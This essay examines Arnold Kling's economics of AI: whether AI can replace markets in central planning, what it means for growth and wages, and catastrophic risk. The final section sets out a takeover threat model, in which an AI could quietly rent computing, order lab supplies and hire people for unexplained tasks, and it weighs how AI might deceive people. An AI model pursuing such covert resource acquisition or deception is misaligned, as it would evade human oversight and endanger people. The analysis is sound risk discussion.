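Davidson borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling. If someone asked what you would pay for a can of grapefruit sparkling water, you probably couldn't say. You would find out when you had to choose, perhaps at an airport where the can costs $1.99 and the drinking fountain is free, or at a café after a five-mile walk on a hot day. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes the same point about fire insurance for a new home, and claims that nobody could have known how much insurance the buyer would choose until the buyer decided.

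The examples show that people may not know their own preferences in advance, but not that others couldn't predict them. Even a preference that forms at the moment of choice can be predictable. An insurer that has dealt with thousands of similar buyers might guess the amount quite well, and Davidson himself allows that AI could use local weather and past sales to forecast demand for cold drinks.

New products are harder to predict. Sony launched the Walkman in 1979 although its surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. Cosmos Institute concludes that Sony could not have arrived at the Walkman by surveying more people, since the demand for it came partly from the product itself. But Akio Morita, the co-founder who pushed for it, had noticed people taking large stereos to the beach. A machine could have observed that too. It would still have had to guess what that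 meant, and only sales could have confirmed the guess, as with Apple's headset.

Fashions can also change before a plan is carried out. Samothrakis repeats a story from the film-maker Adam Curtis about Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, whose computers predicted that people would want stacked heels. By the time the factories had their instructions, the heels had gone out of fashion. The story is second-hand, and faster factories might have avoided the failure, but people's tastes also depend on what others are wearing.

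The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes this kind of influence central to his argument in *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024). He says nobody could have predicted in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation, because too many factors matter and people respond to one another. He also cites a contest in which 160 research teams applied machine learning to years of data on families with unmarried parents to predict what would happen to them next. According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, the models did only slightly better than chance.

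That contest is weaker evidence about planning than it seems, because a bakery needs to know how many loaves it will sell, which is easier to predict than whether a particular family will buy bread. The Taylor Swift example is more relevant because it concerns a total, and social influence can make totals unpredictable too. According to The Regulatory Review, Sunstein accepts that AI may give accurate ranges of probability and that some of these may narrow as AI improves, but he thinks others never will.

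Two philosophical arguments against central planning are meant to hold however capable AI becomes. In *Central Planning, Computing Technology, and Economic Problems* (2025), the economist Dawid Megger answers writers he calls "cybersocialists", including Samothrakis for an earlier paper. Ludwig von Mises, who began the debate about socialist planning in 1920, had argued that planners could not compare costs without money prices. Megger grants the cybersocialists an important point against this, that an algorithm can work out which sets of goods are feasible without any common unit. But he argues that a computer can list physical objects and not economic goods, because an object becomes an economic good only through the purpose someone has for it. A laptop, for example, may be a toy to one person and a tool to another.

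Megger also suggests, following the physicist Roger Penrose, that human judgment may not be algorithmic. Even if that were true, a model can predict what people do with their laptops without judging as they do. His more useful point is that entrepreneurs who act on an opportunity change the conditions everyone else is responding to, so a plan based on the old conditions is out of date.

In *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, the philosopher Emanuele Martinelli responds to the successors of Oskar Lange, the economist who proposed that computers could do the market's work. Martinelli distinguishes agents that find ways to reach a given goal from agents that set new goals. He puts entrepreneurs in the second group and argues that neither AI nor a planning board can replace them. He also requires planners to give each person in a town exactly the car they would have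 bought in a free market. That standard is so high that even real markets don't meet it, because dealers run out and buyers settle for other cars.

Whether AI can set new goals is partly an empirical question. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention Project Vend, in which the AI company Anthropic let a language model run a small shop. The shop made no profit and the model made some absurdly bad decisions, but they can imagine a later version doing much better. If it did, that would count against Martinelli's view of AI. It would not show that central planning works, because an AI that wins customers from rivals at market prices is acting as an entrepreneur within a market.

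### Can simulated consumers replace a market test?

A planner with accurate copies of consumers could offer the copies a product before anyone built it. Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered questions as that person. On a long-running survey of social attitudes, the copies matched their originals' answers about 69 percent of the time. People asked again two weeks later repeated about 81 percent of their own answers, so the copies did about 85 percent as well as the people themselves. The copies did less well in economic games, such as deciding how much money to share with a stranger.

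A later test, *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025) by Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues, was less encouraging. They built copies of members of a US panel of about 2,000 people, each of whom had already answered some 500 questions, and compared the copies with the originals in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answers and the copy's was about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The copies also varied less than real people. Detailed personal data helped to show how people differed, but did little to improve predictions of the average answer, which a planner would need most when deciding how much to produce.

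Both studies used models that are now old, so copies made with newer models may do better. But the studies mostly compared answers to questions, not purchases, in which people have to give something up.

If the copies became good enough to choose as their originals would at any price, a planner could run a market inside a computer and read off the prices. That would be a serious answer to Kling. The planner would also need copies of producers, including those who would have found a cheaper method, and the copies would have to influence one another as real people do. Somebody would have to keep updating the copies from real behaviour, and if people no longer chose among priced goods, the planner would lose its best source of updates.

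### Planning a firm and planning an economy

According to Megger, several advocates of planning cite Walmart as proof that planning works on a large scale, since companies like it are bigger than many countries. Davidson answers with an argument from the economist Murray Rothbard. A carmaker that owns a steelworks can judge whether the steelworks is profitable by valuing its steel at the price other firms pay. If the carmaker owned every steelworks and every business that used steel, no such price would exist, and its accountants would have to invent one. Rothbard concluded that a firm can grow only as long as outside markets still price the goods it passes between its divisions.

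Davidson's historical example is less convincing. In the early 1920s, General Motors built an elaborate system for sending information to head office, but discovered in the downturn of 1924 that it had no reliable figures for sales of its cars. Davidson sees this as proof that planning inside a firm depends on information from outside markets. But the company fixed the problem by collecting better data, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig would expect. It made dealers report their sales and paid another firm for data on new registrations.

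Rothbard's argument holds even though his example is weak, and it explains why the growth of firms need not be a problem for Kling's view. Kling already accepts that managers plan inside firms. Walmart can decide centrally what goes on every shelf, but the prices and wages it pays still depend on what others would pay, and its customers can shop elsewhere. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, similarly expects AI planning in firms and governments to work best within a competitive market. The two sides would conflict only if AI led firms to merge until important inputs no longer had outside prices. Nothing in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model would prevent such mergers, because the model leaves those prices out.

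### Evidence that would decide the dispute

Further growth at Walmart would therefore not refute Kling. Simulated consumers would count against him if they repeatedly predicted the sales of unfamiliar products, including those that fail, as well as a trial launch does. A large organization would be stronger evidence if it valued its inputs and chose which new products to fund without using outside prices, and still matched competing firms on cost and on what customers wanted. It would have to keep doing this as tastes and technology changed, because one success could be luck.

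Brynjolfsson and Hitzig suggest testing their theory by studying whether firms that adopt AI move decisions towards headquarters. It would count against the theory if firms recorded their workers' know-how and then gave local managers more authority, or if, as Goldfarb thinks possible, small firms with the same AI took business from large ones. If recorded knowledge went out of date so quickly that headquarters had to keep consulting local experts, centralization would still be possible but would bring smaller gains than their model implies.

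## What Kling's economics implies for growth, work and catastrophic risk

Kling has written about the economics of machine intelligence since at least 2000, and he has changed his mind about parts of it. Kling (2000), in *Autoregressive Models*, considered a forecast by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that computers would account for over 99 percent of all intelligence on earth within a century. Kurzweil relied heavily on Moore's Law, the rule that the area of a transistor halves every one to two years. Kling objected that this extends a trend without explaining it. Chipmakers invest in faster chips only while customers will pay for them, and he doubted that people could absorb change quickly enough to keep demand growing, an obstacle he called "adoption drag or cultural friction". He also suspected that the fall in the cost of computing was nearly over, but it continued for many years.

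He soon took the optimistic case more seriously. In 2003 he wrote on Econlib that if the technology optimists were right, economic growth would dwarf the cost of Social Security and Medicare, the American programmes for pensions and health care in old age. He still thought it safest to reform both. One reader replied that Social Security benefits rise with wages, so faster growth raises the programme's costs as well as its revenue.

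Two years later, Kling (2005), in *Kurzweilomics*, turned Kurzweil's ideas into numbers. Kurzweil held that the rate of innovation doubles every decade. Kling supposed that productivity growth would double with it, from 3.5 percent a year in the decade to 2005 to 7 percent in the next decade and 14 percent in the one after. Productivity in 2025 would then be

$$1.07^{10} \times 1.14^{10} \approx 7.3$$

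times its 2005 level, and average income would rise from $35,000 to over $250,000. The country could pay off its debts the way a lottery winner pays off a car loan. Kling hoped this would happen, but he was uncomfortable watching the government take on obligations in the meantime, and he said in the same essay that he was sceptical about artificial intelligence. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the think tank the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes his most excited passage without the "if" clauses, which makes him sound more convinced than he was.

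The boom did not come. By FAI's figures, real output per person rose by about 60 percent in those twenty years. Kurzweil's explanation is that GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital services. That may be true, but a government cannot tax value that never appears in a transaction, so that value would not help pay the debt.

Kling asked his readers on Econlib (2005) how anyone would know that much faster growth was coming until it had almost arrived. FAI's essay contains a partial answer. Its author fitted a simple statistical model to American growth since late 2020 and found that a single quarter of growth at an annual rate of 10 percent would fall well outside the model's range. A quarter at 5 percent would not, so it would be poor evidence that AI had changed the trend.

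Kling (2025) announced an essay on AI in the policy journal *National Affairs*, and he has kept returning to the subject in his newsletter, *In My Tribe*. In *Beyond Language Models*, he divides the world into digital, physical and social realms, each more complex than the one before, and he thinks language models have mastered only the digital one. Curing cancer is a physical problem, and perhaps partly a social one. Education is a social problem because pupils need a reason to work, however good the software is. He also classes cybersecurity as social, since anything that makes it easier for him to reach his bank account also makes it easier for a criminal to impersonate him. He is grateful for the tools, but doubts that "genuine artificial intelligence is close at hand".

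In 2000, Kling doubted that people would want ever more machine intelligence. He now uses it enthusiastically but has doubts about its reach. The three realms are a loose guide to what AI can do, because a model can help design a cancer drug without leaving the digital realm. They are more useful as a guide to where the drug is tested, since someone still has to give it to patients and wait for the results.

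### Growth when AI speeds up some stages

The economist Charles Jones makes a similar argument about whole economies. In a passage quoted in *AI Links, 8/21/2026* (Kling, 2026), Jones writes that automating intelligence could well speed up growth, but "weak links" will probably delay the gains. For example, a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute. Kling calls this "a fairly standard economist's take".

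Suppose a product costs $100, of which $40 goes to design, $40 to manufacturing and $20 to selling, and AI cuts the cost of design by 90 percent.

| Stage | Before AI | Design 90% cheaper | Manufacture and selling also halved | Every stage 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | $40 | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Manufacture | $40 | $40 | $20 | $4 |
| Selling | $20 | $20 | $10 | $2 |
| Total | $100 | $64 | $34 | $10 |

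The 90 percent fall in design costs reduces the total by only 36 percent, and the total would still be $60 if design were free. Any further savings depend on robots, materials, energy and getting a customer's attention.

A fall in cost to $64 can still matter a great deal, because a product that buyers value at $80 and that was previously unprofitable can now be made at a profit. In Kling's terms, a new pattern of sustainable specialization and trade (PSST) has become possible. If every stage becomes 90 percent cheaper, a firm can try ten products for what one used to cost. Buyers must still decide whether they want any of them, and the firm wastes $10 on each one that nobody wants.

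For a whole economy, Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports one of Jones's illustrative calculations. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of all inputs, GDP would rise by 19 percent. A standard production formula shows how the gain can be so small. Let $s$ be the share of inputs that AI can supply and $x$ the amount of them relative to today. Output relative to today is

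$$Y = \left(s\,x^{\rho} + (1-s)\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is a negative number, and a more negative $\rho$ means that one input is a worse substitute for another. As AI makes $x$ enormous, the first term shrinks to nothing and output approaches $(1-s)^{1/\rho}$. With $s = 0.5$ and $\rho = -4$ this is 1.19, which matches Jones's figure. With $\rho = -1$, the same automation doubles output. The share matters too. Keeping $\rho$ at $-4$, automating 90 percent of inputs raises output by 78 percent, and automating 99 percent more than triples it.

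Kling's economics gives a reason to distrust the low figure as a long-run forecast. The formula estimates the effect of making some tasks nearly free while the list of tasks stays the same. In Kling's account, entrepreneurs would change the list by looking for products that use a lot of cheap thinking and little of whatever remains scarce. His framework suggests that the gains will come slowly, as they did with the small electric motor, but it doesn't limit how large they could become.

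Institutions can slow the search. In the same August 2026 post, Kling writes that universities were far ahead of private companies in using the Internet when he launched his website in 1994. He thinks they no longer have that lead with AI.

### Can intelligence replace trial and error?

Producing ideas faster does not guarantee faster growth. In a comment on Kling's 2005 Econlib post, the economist Barkley Rosser observed that patenting had been accelerating for decades, while productivity growth had changed little from decade to decade. He thought research might bring diminishing returns.

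The cost example suggests another explanation. A patent covers an idea for something new, but somebody still has to find a way to make it at a price buyers will pay. Patents are also a crude measure of invention, because many cover ideas nobody ever uses. The comparison dates from long before AI could do research, so it is weak evidence about how much AI could shorten the search.

AI has the greatest advantage where ideas can be checked quickly and cheaply. In mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line, AI has proved major theorems. A model can discard many failed attempts because each one uses only computing time.

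A new consumer product has no such checker. Sales figures take months to come in and depend on what rivals do, and after a failed launch the maker may not know whether the design, the price or the timing was at fault.

How long a search takes depends on the number of trials and the length of each one. AI can reduce the number by making better guesses, and it can shorten any part of a trial that consists of thinking or coding. It can't shorten a five-year test of a medical implant unless some early measurement reliably predicts the result. Where such a measurement exists, progress could be very fast, and people may not know in advance which fields have one. Kling has good reason to say that intelligence doesn't remove the need for experiments, but he has much less basis for guessing how many a very capable system would need.

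### New work and its wages

The implications of PSST for jobs in an age of AI are partly inferred, since the theory predates AI chatbots. AI makes some tasks so cheap that the patterns of specialization built on them stop being profitable, and entrepreneurs have to find new uses for the workers. Because nobody can list the new jobs in advance, a failure to name them is not evidence that they will never exist, but nobody can promise that they will arrive soon either.

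In his August 2026 post, Kling quotes a finding by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen that is consistent with a slow adjustment. They find no economy-wide job losses, but employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI is about 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of similar workers in less exposed occupations. Kling adds no comment. One possible reason for the gap is that new graduates lack the kind of knowledge that his fictional programmer Cheryl has of her bank's mortgage system. The comparison alone cannot show that AI caused the gap, since exposed industries may have cut hiring for other reasons.

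AI could also shorten the search for new patterns of specialization, because an entrepreneur who can build a working prototype in an afternoon can test more ideas about what people might do for one another. But AI may differ from the machines in Kling's historical examples. Tractors displaced farm workers but could not do the new jobs in factories and offices, whereas AI may be able to do many of the new jobs too. The definition of PSST does not require the specialists to be human.

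The usual reply is comparative advantage. Even if AI is better at everything, leaving some tasks to people frees computers to do whatever is most valuable. The economist Josh Hendrickson gives the hopeful case in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (2026). The principle is sound, but it guarantees only that both sides can gain from trade, not that a worker will earn any particular wage.

Suppose that an hour of computing would earn $r$ in its best other use, and that a person needs $k$ hours to do what the computer does in one. An employer choosing between them will pay the person at most

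$$w = \frac{r}{k}$$

an hour. To take invented numbers, if computing is scarce and an hour of it could earn $1,000 in drug research, someone who takes ten hours over the computer's one-hour task can earn up to $100 an hour. If computers become so plentiful that the spare hour would earn only $5, the most she can get is 50 cents. Comparative advantage holds in both cases.

The hopeful case therefore needs $r$ to stay high, a condition that Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* makes explicit. It argues that people may keep good jobs however capable AI becomes, if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of computing power or restrictions on data centres. It also warns that AI could take up the land and energy needed for food and housing. Workers would then suffer even if their money wages held up.

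Wages can also fall well before AI does everything. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, distinguish between automating an occupation's expert tasks and automating its simple ones. If AI takes over the hardest tasks, more people can do the rest. Employment in the occupation can then grow, but the new workers tend to push wages down even though each worker produces more. Navigation software, for instance, lets someone drive a taxi without having memorized the city.

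PSST is therefore an incomplete guide to workers' welfare. Kling calls a job sustainable if the employer covers costs and the worker does at least as well as in the next best alternative. When the alternatives get worse, a badly paid job can pass that test. The gains would go to customers and to the owners of computers, land and successful firms, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument about concentration gives some reason to expect few owners. Kling's theory explains why new jobs may emerge, but not whether they would pay enough for people to live well.

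### From limits on planning to limits on danger

An AI that cannot plan an economy might still be able to take control of the world, and Kling's own economics helps to explain why. Someone persuaded by his Reason essay might conclude otherwise, but Kling does not make that argument in the essay.

An AI could gain power without knowing what millions of people value and what it would cost to supply it, which a planner would have to find out to replace markets. The Soviet state held power for about seventy years even though its planners never solved this knowledge problem. An AI that took control and then ran the economy badly would confirm Kling's argument about planning, but it would still harm the people living under it.

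A dangerous AI could use markets without having to replace them. In Hayek's example, tin users respond to a change in price without knowing what caused it. An AI with money could likewise rent computers, order laboratory supplies and hire people for small tasks, and few of the people involved would need to know what the tasks were for. Like any buyer, it would not need the suppliers' tacit knowledge, because their prices would already reflect it.

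Dependence on markets would limit an AI in some ways. An AI that needs chips and electricity needs the specialists who produce them, so it would have a reason to keep the human economy running, at least until machines could do that work. People would also change their behaviour once they suspected something, and the AI could not rehearse a takeover in the real world. If it had to learn by trial and error, some of its errors would probably be visible.

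These considerations fit a gradual danger better than a sudden one. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The reviewer reports that many other researchers are less convinced that a single system will rapidly become able to defeat all of humanity, but still see a real chance of a takeover as AIs become "more deeply integrated into our economies and militaries". Some expect several competing AIs to grow more powerful over years, giving people many chances to catch them and take precautions. Kling's emphasis on feedback and adjustment makes that slower course more plausible, but it doesn't show that people would use those chances well.

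His claim about the social realm is a better reason for reassurance, because if AI handles people poorly, it will have trouble persuading or deceiving them. But how well AI does this has to be tested, and the results can change with each new model. Deceiving people is also easier than economic planning, since a swindler needs to understand only a few victims and can move on from those who see through the scheme.

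People could also use AI to do harm even if the AI has no goals of its own. In the passage Kling quotes, Jones warns that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow its benefits, because breaking a single link can disable a whole chain. Someone with an AI that is superhuman at software engineering could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A saboteur could block the product in the cost example by stopping just its design, manufacture or selling. Specialization makes this worse because each person relies on many strangers. People in markets repair such damage by finding substitutes, as Hayek's tin users did, but that works best when the loss is small and substitutes exist. A pandemic or a long failure of the payment system might meet neither condition.

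Kling's cycle of experimentation, evaluation and evolution works only if society can survive the mistakes and those who make them bear the losses. A company that trains a dangerous system may earn a profit until the disaster, much as a polluting factory can look sustainable while its pollution harms the neighbours. Regulators would face a knowledge problem in deciding which systems are dangerous, and Kling's warnings about expert management apply to them. But waiting for losses to reveal a mistake does not work if nobody survives to learn from it.
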